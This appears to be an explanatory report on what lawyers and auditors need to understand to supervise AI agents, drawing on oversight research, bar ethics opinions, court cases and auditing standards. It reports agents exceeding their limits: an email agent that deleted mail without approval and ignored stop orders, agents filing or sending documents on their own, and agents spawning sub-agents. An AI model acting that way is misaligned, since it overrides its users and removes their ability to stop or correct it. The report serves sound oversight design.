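# What a professional must understand to supervise an AI agent

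## What supervising an agent involves

An AI agent is a software system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and acts through tools such as email, files or a web browser. The supervisor follows that work, corrects or stops it when it goes wrong, and answers for the result. In law, medicine and accounting, the supervisor usually knows the profession well but has no technical training in AI. Products for these professionals are arriving fast. In October 2026, Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant, becoming the fourth AI giant in five months to build a legal product line, by Ambrogi's count (*Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, 2026).

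Suppose a customer sues a small manufacturer over a contract, and the manufacturer's lawyer wants the case dismissed. She gives an agent the complaint (the document that opens the lawsuit) and a page of notes on her client's side of the story. The agent searches a database of case law, chooses three arguments, drafts and formats a motion to dismiss, and fills in the court's electronic filing form so that it is ready to submit.

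Most of this is already on sale. *A polished draft is not a legal argument* (Colbert, 2026) announced a brief-writing agent, Westlaw Brief Builder, in August. According to Thomson Reuters' *How AI is learning to work like a senior associate*, it pauses for the lawyer four times: to confirm the facts and parties, to present proposed arguments, to show the reasoning and citations behind each one, and to produce the formatted brief. That description does not include the filing step, but Thomson Reuters' *Agentic AI in legal settings* warns that agents can file documents or write to clients based on faulty reasoning before anyone steps in.

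Each pause lets the lawyer catch a different kind of mistake. When the agent lists the facts, she can correct a wrong date in seconds. When it proposes arguments, she can strike one that concedes something the client will need later. When it shows its citations, she can read the cases. By the time the brief is formatted, the wrong date may appear across twelve pages, and one of the arguments may depend on it. Once the motion is filed, she can correct mistakes only in front of the court and her opponent.

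### Agents, traces and approval points

When a chatbot answers a legal question, the lawyer decides whether to use the answer in a brief, so any harm depends on what she does with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. To be included in the index, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change things in the world and handle loosely worded instructions. In practice, it had to be able to use tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step direction, and to write to a computer as well as read from it.

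Staufer and colleagues note that one chat window may cover everything from plain questions to actions on live websites, so users may not anticipate which request will set off a real transaction. For example, a lawyer who types "get this ready for the court" may not know whether the agent will only prepare the document or also file it.

Two features decide how much of an agent's work a supervisor can follow and interrupt. A trace is the record an agent leaves of its plan, actions, sources and stated reasons. In the lawyer's case it would list the searches, the opinions the agent opened and its reason for dropping a fourth argument. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes such records as something developers provide in order to make oversight possible. They vary a good deal. Of the 30 general-purpose products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, ten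 gave detailed traces and six gave only summarised reasoning without the detailed record of tool use. (Tools built solely for legal work fell outside the index, and may do better or worse.)

An approval point is a moment at which the agent must stop until a person agrees to its next action. If nobody is paying attention, the work waits at an approval point, whereas an agent with only a stop button carries on. Twenty of the 30 products had some documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that ran autonomously had none documented.

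### Two kinds of ignorance

The lawyer can be ignorant in two ways, and they lead to different mistakes.

A contract lawyer may not know how AI works, particularly what her own agent can access and where it tends to fail. Say she does not realise that it can search every client's files at the firm, and it puts a reworded paragraph from another client's confidential memo into her draft. Her skill in contract law would not have led her to look for this. Thomson Reuters attributes this sort of leak to a single wrong permission setting and says the leak can recur until someone notices.

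A supervisor may also not know the subject. A court generally decides a motion to dismiss on what the complaint alleges. If the agent has built its best argument on facts found only in the client's notes, that argument is likely to fail, however well it reads. An experienced litigator would probably see this on a first reading, but someone who rarely goes to court might find the same passage the most persuasive in the brief.

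A tax lawyer who uses an agent on a tax question knows the law but doesn't understand AI. A solo practitioner who uses one on a case outside her specialty lacks knowledge of both. The engineer who built the agent could explain every search in its trace without noticing that the agent's motion was legally unsound.

Supervisors seem to need some knowledge of both the subject and AI models. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns subject experts to judge outputs, but adds that oversight increasingly requires understanding how models behave and err. Subject knowledge seems more important for catching mistakes in finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that skill in the subject was associated with catching an agent's hidden errors, while experience with agents was not. The participants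 were programmers, so the result applies to lawyers only by analogy.

Experts may also not notice when a task falls outside their expertise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts over-rely on AI too, especially in work slightly outside their field. Their example is an experienced developer using an agent to code in an unfamiliar programming language. The legal equivalent might be an employment lawyer with a pensions question, who knows only enough to find the answer plausible.

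### Four conditions for effective oversight

A supervisor needs more than knowledge to be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used account of what else is needed. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they treat four conditions as together necessary and sufficient for a person to avert a risk reliably. The person must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), know about both the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry out the action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

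Participants in a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed the same four conditions in the summer of 2025. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. One working group described oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends heavily on the other layers. The group also held that training and good design make oversight possible but are not oversight themselves, so a lawyer's course on AI would not count as supervision.

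The motion to dismiss shows how any one condition can fail while the other three hold.

A supervisor needs the power to stop the agent in time. The lawyer may spot the flawed argument, understand it and want to stop the filing, but find that the agent submitted the form a minute ago or that pressing stop does nothing. Sterz and colleagues call a control of this kind a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give influence. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta. She had told an email agent called OpenClaw to suggest deletions and do nothing until she approved. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working memory, and her instruction was lost in the compression. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening she ordered it to stop, but it went on deleting.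 IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts that she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue knew far more about AI than most lawyers ever will, and she was alert and willing to intervene, but during those minutes she had no working way to stop the agent.

Her case does not seem to be isolated. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent incidents, reports that in 54 of one group of 60 incidents, users could intervene only late or not at all. In 17 of another group of 42, the interaction continued even after users tried to interrupt it. The study selected cases in which something went wrong, so its figures don't show how often users in general can't stop an agent in time.

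*Access to the facts.* Now the filing waits for the lawyer's approval, the stop button works, and she is rested and conscientious. But the screen shows a clean brief with a green tick beside each citation, and nothing indicates that the facts in the second argument came from her client's notes. Gaube and colleagues divide access to the facts into three parts: the information has to be available, the supervisor has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A better interface can help with the first two, but a supervisor who doesn't know the subject can still fail at the third. A label reading "source: client notes" means little to someone who does not know the rule about complaints. Access need not be complete, however. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, and allow the supervisor to be unsure or even ignorant about the rest.

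*Self-control.* A seasoned litigator who sees the label on the screen and knows exactly what it means may still click through if it is her fortieth approval of the day. Self-control here includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues count it as missing when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as it might for someone watching over a fleet of driverless cars. Mitchell and colleagues describe the form of this problem peculiar to agents as "approval fatigue", in which the agent asks for approval so often that the user stops looking at what she is agreeing to. Adding approval points can therefore give a supervisor more power while wearing down her attention.

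*Intentions.* The litigator sees the label, knows the argument is weak and could easily send it back, but she approves it because she has agreed to a fixed fee and the client wants the motion filed today. Sterz and colleagues trace this sort of failure to conflicts between roles, such as when a hiring manager must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the strongest candidates. Professionals who use agents usually have such a conflict, because the person checking the work also gains from finishing it. Requiring the litigator to explain her decisions may make her more attentive, but if she has to write a report whenever she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it.

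In practice, these failures overlap more than the cases suggest. Exhaustion makes people miss facts as well as lose focus, and someone who never looks at a trace soon loses the access it gave her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work may make good intentions more likely, so motives may depend partly on how the job is designed. Separating the failures still helps with diagnosis, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, a course on how language models work would not have helped the litigator with the fixed fee.

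Sterz and colleagues argue that power, access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a supervisor who lacks them is not morally responsible for the harm she failed to prevent. They warn against reading this as a legal test, and she may still be accountable under professional rules for work she signs. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of control" for this arrangement, in which the human has the responsibility but lacks the means to prevent the harm.

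### Errors that look like good work

A silent error is a mistake in work that looks complete and passes the checks the supervisor can see. Dissanayake and colleagues built such errors into their experiment by having a coding agent deliver programs that broke a stated requirement but passed the visible tests. The lawyer's brief contains the same kind of error. All the cases it cites exist and its quotations are accurate, so a citation checker finds nothing wrong, but its argument rests on facts the court will probably not consider.

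Silent errors do the most harm when combined with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or over contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere, so laziness is a poor explanation for it. After nineteen sound briefs, the lawyer has good reason to skim the twentieth, even if that is the bad one.

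Two numbers describe how well a supervisor reviews an agent's work. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she flags. Suppose she reviews 200 motions, of which 20 contain a serious error. If she flags 15 of the 20, her hit rate is 75 per cent. If she also flags 18 of the 180 sound ones, her false alarm rate is 10 per cent, and more than half of the 33 motions she sends back have nothing wrong with them. Both numbers are needed because a supervisor who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate but a false alarm rate of 100 per cent.

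### What "minimum" means

A supervisor must understand at least enough to catch the errors that matter with a tolerable amount of effort. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting, and the legal working group in Langer and colleagues concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight involves a value judgment. Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter and how much effort is tolerable.

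How much an error matters depends on whom it harms and whether anyone can undo it. A clumsy sentence makes the motion slightly less polished, but an argument the court will not hear may cause the client to lose the motion. Supervision also has to take little enough work that the agent is still worth using. If the lawyer repeats all of the agent's research, she will catch nearly every error but save no time. False alarms add work too, because somebody has to rework each sound motion she sends back.

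The minimum a supervisor must understand therefore depends on the person, the tool and the task. If an agent shows the source of each factual statement and cannot file without approval, the lawyer needs to know less about the tool than if it did neither, but just as much about the law. For some tasks, reading about AI may not be enough to bring a given supervisor up to the minimum. A solo practitioner who does not know what a court will consider on a motion to dismiss needs to learn that rule or have a litigator read the brief before it goes out.

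## What lawyers must understand about a tool they delegate to

Professional rules set part of that minimum for American lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes and enforce through discipline. The two that matter most to a lawyer who hands work to an agent are Rule 1.1, on competence, and Rule 5.3, on supervising help from people who are not lawyers.

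Rule 1.1 requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" to represent the client. In 2012 the ABA added, in an official note that is now Comment 8, that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology relevant to their practice. The lawyer whose agent drafted the motion to dismiss therefore has to know what a court will consider on such a motion and something about the agent.

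Rule 5.3 has three parts, which Fucile's *Good Help* sets out in Washington State's version. First, a firm's managers must take measures that give reasonable assurance that nonlawyers act compatibly with the lawyers' duties. (Rule 5.1 requires similar measures for the firm's lawyers.) Second, the lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure the same. Third, a lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly approved it, or if, as a manager or direct supervisor, she learned of it in time to prevent or limit the damage and did nothing.

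That last part fits agents badly. When a paralegal is about to file a defective motion, someone may have hours to notice. An agent can file it within a minute, so the lawyer may learn of the problem too late to prevent it. If the rule covers agents at all, it must apply mainly to what she did before starting the agent.

### How much understanding, and how much checking

The ABA's ethics committee issued its first opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the committee decided that lawyers need not become experts but must reasonably understand the capabilities and limitations of the specific technology they might use. Because the duty covers the specific technology, a lawyer needs more than a general course on language models, which would not tell her whether her own agent can search other clients' files.

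The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), published as Formal Opinion 2026-01, spells out the ABA standard: a lawyer should know what a tool can and cannot do, which weaknesses and dangers have already come to light, and in what ways its results may go wrong. Alabama also treats the choice of tool as a matter of competence, so a lawyer who buys one without looking into its accuracy or its handling of data may already have fallen short. (Auditors who rely on an outside specialist work under a comparable standard.)

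A lawyer who understands an AI tool must still check its work. Under Opinion 512, submitting AI-generated work without independent verification can breach both Rule 1.1 and Rule 3.3, which requires candour towards the court. But the amount of checking can vary. Opinion 512 states that a tool designed for legal practice, or one doing a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives her good reason to rely on it. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts may not have to read them all if she first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds its summaries accurate.

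The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) sharply criticises this allowance, arguing that past experience is a weak basis for checking less because vendors keep changing their products. The committee itself had called the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cited a Stanford study in which AI systems from leading legal research companies hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Yet a lawyer who has never caught her research tool inventing a case could read the opinion as permission to check its citations less carefully.

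The same article points out that the contracts example leaves out how much is at stake, whether the tested contracts resemble the rest, and whether the tool has changed since the test. A clean test also proves less than it seems to. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries from a set of 500 contracts and finds no mistakes, the tool could still be unreliable. A tool that gets one contract in ten wrong would pass that test about 12 per cent of the time, and would leave nearly 50 bad summaries among the rest. With a very large set, the lawyer would need to check about 300 summaries and find no mistakes to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred was wrong.

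The criticism seems right about citations, which take minutes to look up and can get a lawyer into serious trouble if they are false. It is less persuasive about generating ideas, since a bad idea does little harm if the lawyer rejects it. The Stanford figures are also old for this technology, and current products may do much better. Better products would not remove the risk, though, because people tend to check a good tool less. The article proposes verifying according to risk, and treating anything that may affect advice, filings, factual statements or a client's rights as unverified until a lawyer has confirmed it.

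California's legislature has removed most of lawyers' discretion over whether to check citations in court filings. Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI and from filing papers with citations they have not personally verified (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). The law firm Holland & Knight reads the second requirement as covering every citation, including those that come from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. Good experience with a tool would therefore not excuse a lawyer from checking its citations. The firm adds that reasonable verification of AI output may mean confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point it is cited for. A green tick beside a citation might confirm that the authority exists, but probably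 not that it supports the lawyer's point.

### What California asks lawyers to know about an agent

Opinion 512 concerned generative AI in general. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar of California to consider guidance specifically on agents, and the bar's ethics committee watched live demonstrations of them before revising its advice. The bar's board approved the resulting *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in May 2026. The guidance is unusually concrete about what a lawyer has to find out.

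The lawyer must first understand how far the agent's autonomy extends. The bar worries that an agent that orders the legal steps and ranks the issues will shape strategy, which competence requires the lawyer to control. In the motion to dismiss, the agent considered four arguments and dropped one. That was a strategic decision, and the lawyer can review it only if she knows that her agent discards arguments and where it records them. The bar states explicitly that competence involves more than catching hallucinations such as invented cases.

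A lawyer must also know when the agent may act without a prompt. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of an agent that detects a newly opened file, drafts a response to the other side's request for evidence, emails it to the client, enters the filing deadline in the calendar and updates the firm's records, all without further input from the lawyer. A lawyer who assumes her agent waits for instructions would have no reason to check for these actions.

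Lawyers may find it harder to establish what data the agent can reach. The State Bar of California lists email, messaging, document systems, client files and calendars, and warns that a badly configured agent may disclose one client's information in another client's matter. It is easy to underestimate an agent's access by looking only at its task. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) quotes the Florida Bar's example of a lawyer who gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage her calendar. The agent could then assign other agents to review her emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people attending and develop agendas.

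California lawyers cannot rely on a vendor's marketing alone to learn what happens to their data. They may have to read the terms of use or the technical documentation, and in some circumstances consult an IT or security professional. A supervisor who isn't an expert can therefore get some of her knowledge of the tool from someone else, but she still has to know enough to ask whether the agent can open other clients' files.

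The California bar's general principle is that more autonomy calls for more oversight. Its firmest requirement is that a lawyer must not let an agent send client information outside the firm by email, filing or data transfer without appropriate safeguards and human review. Alabama recommends more specific procedures: a written list of what the agent may do on its own, regular audits of its activity logs, and a documented human review "before any action is taken". If "any action" includes every database search, this review would produce the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. California's focus on what leaves the firm looks easier to follow and protects against most of the harm that cannot be undone.

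Because updates change how a system behaves, the State Bar of California requires lawyers to reassess it periodically, including when they use it for a new kind of legal task, but sets no interval. This requirement is in some tension with Opinion 512's allowance for relying on prior experience, since a lawyer's experience with an earlier version of an agent may be a poor guide to the current one.

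The bar leaves lawyers the least room for judgment on filing. A lawyer must not let an agent file anything by itself, contact the court or make statements in her name. The agent in the example may fill in the electronic form, but the lawyer has to review the motion and approve its submission. To be sure of complying, she has to know which of her requests could cause the agent to file.

In this guidance, the bar advises lawyers on how existing duties apply, but it does not explain how to test whether a lawyer has the understanding it calls for.

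### Is an agent an assistant?

Lawyers already know how to supervise a paralegal under Rule 5.3, but whether the rule also covers AI agents is disputed. Much of the dispute is about one word in the rule's title, which the ABA changed in 2012 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance".

Fucile, a specialist in legal ethics, thinks the rule's new title confirms that it covers independent contractors as well as a firm's employees. In his view, both versions clearly concern human beings, and the rule's reference to the conduct of a "person" supports this reading. He thinks the duties of competence and confidentiality govern lawyers' use of virtual assistants instead. But he was writing in 2024, mainly about chatbots and smart speakers, before agents that prepare a whole motion were generally available.

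Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, read the 2012 changes more broadly, noting that the comments to the retitled rule covered technology-enabled services. But they do not think the rules directly address agents. Meyers, who chairs the law firm Akerman, and Adler, who directs its AI governance, argue that the profession built its supervision around people and limited tools. An agent, they write, has "no license to lose or judgment to train", yet it makes decisions throughout a piece of work.

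State bars have answered the question differently. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, applies Rule 5.3 to the companies that supply chatbots. Lawyers must ensure that the provider performs competently and protects confidential information, which may involve checking its references, security policies and contract terms. They should also look into other companies whose software the product relies on. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) concludes that Oregon lawyers are to supervise the service provider, and that the agent is not an "assistant" under the rule.

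That is a fair reading of most of the opinion, but not quite all of it. Oregon also cites Rule 5.3 when it suggests that a lawyer should approve a chatbot's autonomous actions, which comes close to supervising the software. Its example shows why. A lawyer gives an agent the goal of turning a website visitor into a client. The agent decides that an engagement letter would help and sends one without consulting her. In Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the lawyer may have acquired a client she never meant to represent. No amount of checking the vendor's references would have prevented this. (The opinion covers only marketing and the intake of new clients, so it does not settle how Oregon would treat an agent that drafts motions.)

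Alabama's bar accepts the comparison with staff outright. It considers AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant", and wants lawyers to review the substance of an AI draft as well as its wording, as they would with a new associate's first draft. The State Bar of California instead bases the duty to supervise on competence. A footnote to its guidance says that competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", so the duty exists whether or not software can count as an assistant. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October 2026, combines the two approaches. It puts nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems under one heading on supervision, and adds a separate guideline for agents.

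These readings would lead the lawyer with the motion to look in different places. If she focuses on the provider, as in Oregon, she may discover that the product mixes clients' data, but she will miss the argument that rests on facts outside the complaint. Alabama's approach should lead her to that argument, because a good supervisor would question a new associate about it. The comparison with an associate becomes misleading when she gives instructions. She can expect an associate to remember an order not to file anything. Summer Yue's email agent lost a similar order when it compressed its working memory, so an agent needs a restriction that doesn't depend on its memory, such as having no permission to file.

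California's reading seems the most useful for a nonexpert because it leads her to learn how the agent works. It might also be the strictest. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer answers for an assistant's misconduct only if she ordered it, approved it or knowingly let it happen. If the agent is a tool instead, its actions may count as her own, and that limit would not protect her. None of these state texts settles the question, and it may take a disciplinary case to do so.

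Oregon, Alabama and California differ more in their reasoning than in what they expect of lawyers day to day. All three want a lawyer to approve consequential actions before an agent takes them, although Oregon calls this "prudent", Alabama lists it as a best practice and California forbids autonomous filing outright.

The Florida Bar is considering the more direct approach of naming work that agents should never do. Robert reports that, under its proposed advisory opinion, agents should not take depositions (questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for an attorney's own judgment. The first two limits are easy to apply, but the third is much harder, because choosing the arguments for a motion surely calls for judgment, yet products already on sale propose arguments for a lawyer to accept or reject. A committee is due to vote on the proposal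 in the second week of December 2026, and if it approves, a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

### California's proposed rule amendments

The California Supreme Court had also asked the bar to consider adding its guidance to the official comments on the rules of conduct. The ethics committee's first draft, in March 2026, proposed new comments to six rules. The strictest would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext (2026) pointed out that it made no exception for routine or low-stakes work.

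The committee then softened its proposal. The June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require a lawyer to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of using AI, including its inputs and outputs. The explicit duty to verify now applies to legal authorities that she cites to a court, a client or anyone else. Other comments would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and lawyers to instruct nonlawyer staff in its use. The proposal for Rule 5.3 concerns people who use AI and does not treat the AI itself as a member of staff.

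None of the proposed comments is specific to agents, even though the court had asked about agents. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026), who works for the legal services company Steno, considers this a serious omission. He argues that when an agent takes many steps, a duty to verify "output" can mean checking only the finished document or checking every step. The first may miss an error in an intermediate step, and the second requires the lawyer to redo the research, so she gains nothing from the agent. He also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight, and what adequate supervision would mean for software that works faster than any person.

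Stephens was quoting the March wording, which the committee had replaced by the time his article appeared in July. The new version no longer requires verification of every output, so his objection about redoing all the work is now much weaker. His other point still holds, but it also counts against one of the remedies he discusses, a special exception for agents that would require only a thorough check of the final product. A lawyer who read only the finished brief could miss a paragraph taken from another client's memo, because its wording might not reveal its source.

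LawNext argues instead that the March draft covered agents implicitly, because its duties to verify and supervise would clearly apply to a lawyer whose agent researched and drafted a brief. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, gave the bar's trustees similar reasoning. They said that reminders of existing duties should suffice until AI raises problems that the present rules do not adequately address, but accepted that changes beyond the comments might become necessary. That position is defensible for the duty itself, since a lawyer is responsible for an agent's brief under either draft. It is weaker on what she must learn about the agent, because that list would remain in the guidance, outside the rules and their comments.

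The second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and the bar does not appear to have announced a next step by early December. The proposals still have to go to the bar's trustees, and the state supreme court would have to adopt any change. A New York City Bar Association committee has called for a nationwide framework on AI within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

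### What courts have punished

Courts acted before the bars agreed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to write a brief that cited nonexistent cases. According to Fucile, his defence was that he had not understood how the chatbot worked. The judge sanctioned him and his firm, observing that lawyers must understand the technology they use in practice and remain responsible for what it produces.

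The lawyer didn't know that a chatbot can invent cases, and he didn't look up the ones it gave him. Avoiding either failure would probably have saved him. Knowing about invented cases would have given him reason to check, and a habit of looking up every case would have protected him even if he knew nothing about chatbots. Careful checking can make up for a good deal of ignorance about a tool when checking can reveal the error, but it does much less for errors that leave no sign in the finished document.

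In April 2026, the California bar publicised three disciplinary matters involving AI misuse and fabricated authorities. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports another case, in which an attorney was accused of using nonexistent citations drafted by AI and a State Bar judge declined to refer the attorney to an alternative discipline programme.

Older cases about human assistants suggest other ways a lawyer could fail to supervise an agent. Fucile describes *Richards v. Jain* (2001), in which a paralegal went through files that a client had brought from his former employer, the company he was suing. The paralegal viewed 972 of the company's privileged emails and moved them into the firm's database. The paralegal's supervisors had never explained what to do with such material, and the court cited this failure when it disqualified the firm from the case.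 An agent asked to organise the same files could make the same mistake, and the lawyer would not discover it by proofreading a brief.

In *In re Trejo* (2008), an assistant who kept a solo practitioner's books used the firm's trust account, which holds clients' money, to commit fraud. The lawyer did not know about the fraud, but the Washington Supreme Court disciplined him because he knew he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for the account's ethical requirements to his assistant. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI agents, a lawyer who leaves one running unattended could be at fault for failing to supervise it even if she did not know what it was doing.

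## How medicine and accounting supervise delegated work

The rules for lawyers give little guidance on judging work that a lawyer could not have done herself. Auditors have a written procedure for this. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious error, and those accounts often contain figures she lacks the expertise to check, such as the oil left in a field or the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. She can hire a geologist or an environmental engineer to help, but she alone is responsible for the opinion. International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) governs how far she may rely on such a specialist, known as an auditor's expert. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues ISA 620, and many countries adopt the board's standards with their own additions.

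### Relying on an expert under ISA 620

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates audit in the United Kingdom and publishes the British edition. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019), an auditor must understand the expert's field well enough to set the nature, scope and objectives of the expert's work, and to evaluate whether that work is adequate for the audit. She does not have to be able to do the work. (The FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2025) is the current update.)

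Suppose an actuary estimates what a company owes its pensioners. The auditor should find out which professional standards actuaries follow, which assumptions and methods they generally accept, and what data this actuary will use. The auditor can learn this from earlier audits, courses, colleagues or the actuary. She might find that the estimate depends heavily on life expectancy and on the rate used to discount future payments. She would not need to know how to build a mortality table.

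The auditor must also evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Capability means being able to apply that competence to the job at hand, which may depend on having enough time. Evidence can come from the expert's earlier work, qualifications, licence or publications, and from other auditors who know her. Her expertise has to match the task, since an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions. To assess objectivity, the auditor asks about financial, family and business ties between the expert and the company.

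In January the IAASB (2026) made this step stricter. For audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, an auditor must not use an expert's work if she concludes that the expert lacks the necessary competence, or if she cannot reduce threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. The amended text also states that ethical rules may prohibit using an expert whose competence the auditor cannot determine. This could prevent an auditor from treating an AI agent as an expert if she cannot determine the agent's competence.

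Next, the auditor and the expert agree on the work, in writing where appropriate. The agreement covers the scope, who does what, how they will communicate, and confidentiality. It may also settle who tests the source data and whether the auditor can see the expert's working papers. A more detailed agreement makes sense if the auditor has never used this expert before or the expert will handle sensitive information.

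When the expert's work arrives, the auditor evaluates whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with her other evidence, whether the important assumptions and methods suit the circumstances, and whether the source data are relevant, complete and accurate. She can question the expert, read the working papers, redo calculations or compare the results with published figures. If the data are too technical for her to test, the expert may test them while she supervises or reviews the tests. If the work is inadequate, she has to agree on further work with the expert or carry out more procedures herself. If neither resolves the problem, she may have to qualify her opinion.

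The procedure protects the auditor through outside evidence of the expert's competence and her own inspection of the work. Inspection alone would be weak protection, because someone with a modest grasp of actuarial science can notice an odd assumption but will probably miss a subtly wrong one. Credentials make up for some of this weakness. If an AI agent has no credentials, its supervisor has to rely more on inspection and testing.

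### The American standards

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that the standard for using a specialist's work depends on who hired the specialist. One standard covers specialists who work for the company under audit, another covers those the audit firm employs, and a third covers those the firm engages from outside.

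The PCAOB's *AS 1210*, on outside specialists, is close to ISA 620 but more specific about credentials. The auditor should check the specialist's professional certification or licence, experience in this type of work, and professional reputation and standing. She should not use a specialist who falls short on these criteria. How closely she reviews the work depends on its importance to her conclusion, the risk of a serious misstatement and the specialist's ability. The less objective the specialist is, the more she must test the data, assumptions and methods.

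AS 1210 does not separately require the auditor to understand the specialist's field. In practice she could hardly spot an inappropriate method without some understanding, but ISA 620 states this requirement explicitly and is the better model for a nonexpert. Neither standard requires her to repeat the work. According to CFO Dive, the PCAOB has said that auditors need not duplicate a specialist's work or check that it complies with every technical aspect of the field, although it was discussing the company's own specialists.

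The PCAOB's *AS 1201* covers the supervision of the audit team, including specialists the firm employs. The partner in charge should tell team members the objectives of their procedures and anything that could affect those procedures, direct them to raise significant problems, and review whether the results support the conclusions. Supervision should be closer where the risk is greater or the team member less skilled. Others can help her supervise, but she has to review enough of the documentation herself to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate.

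AS 1201 also makes each team member responsible for raising disagreements or concerns about important accounting issues. A junior auditor who thinks a valuation looks wrong must say so, which means the partner does not have to find every problem by reading the file. An agent has no such duty. It may flag uncertainty if its developers built it to, but it may not register any uncertainty when it is wrong.

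An agent is not strictly a specialist under either system, because AS 1210 applies to a "person (or firm)" and ISA 620 to an individual or organisation. The PCAOB also counts information technology as part of accounting and auditing, so the ordinary rules for supervising the audit team cover an IT specialist who helps an auditor test an agent. According to CalCPA, the professional body for California's accountants, most audit firms believe that existing standards do not prevent them from using AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. In December 2025 the IAASB agreed to develop non-authoritative guidance, rather than new rules, on applying its quality management standards to AI. It said this would let it move faster and adapt as the technology changes (IAASB, 2026).

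### What the ethics code adds

Accountants also follow a code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Revisions that took effect in December 2024 require an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to determine whether that use is appropriate for her purpose. Relevant factors include whether the technology has been tested for that purpose, and whether she can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. She can therefore rely on an expert for some of her knowledge of a tool, much as California allows a lawyer to consult an IT professional.

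It is unclear how well this works in practice. In a June presentation, the IESBA (2026) reported that its technology experts had signalled that adoption was outpacing professional understanding. According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*, the IESBA plans no further changes to the code for now and is writing practical guidance instead. In July the IESBA (2026) released a staff publication on emerging technologies in general and said the next would address AI.

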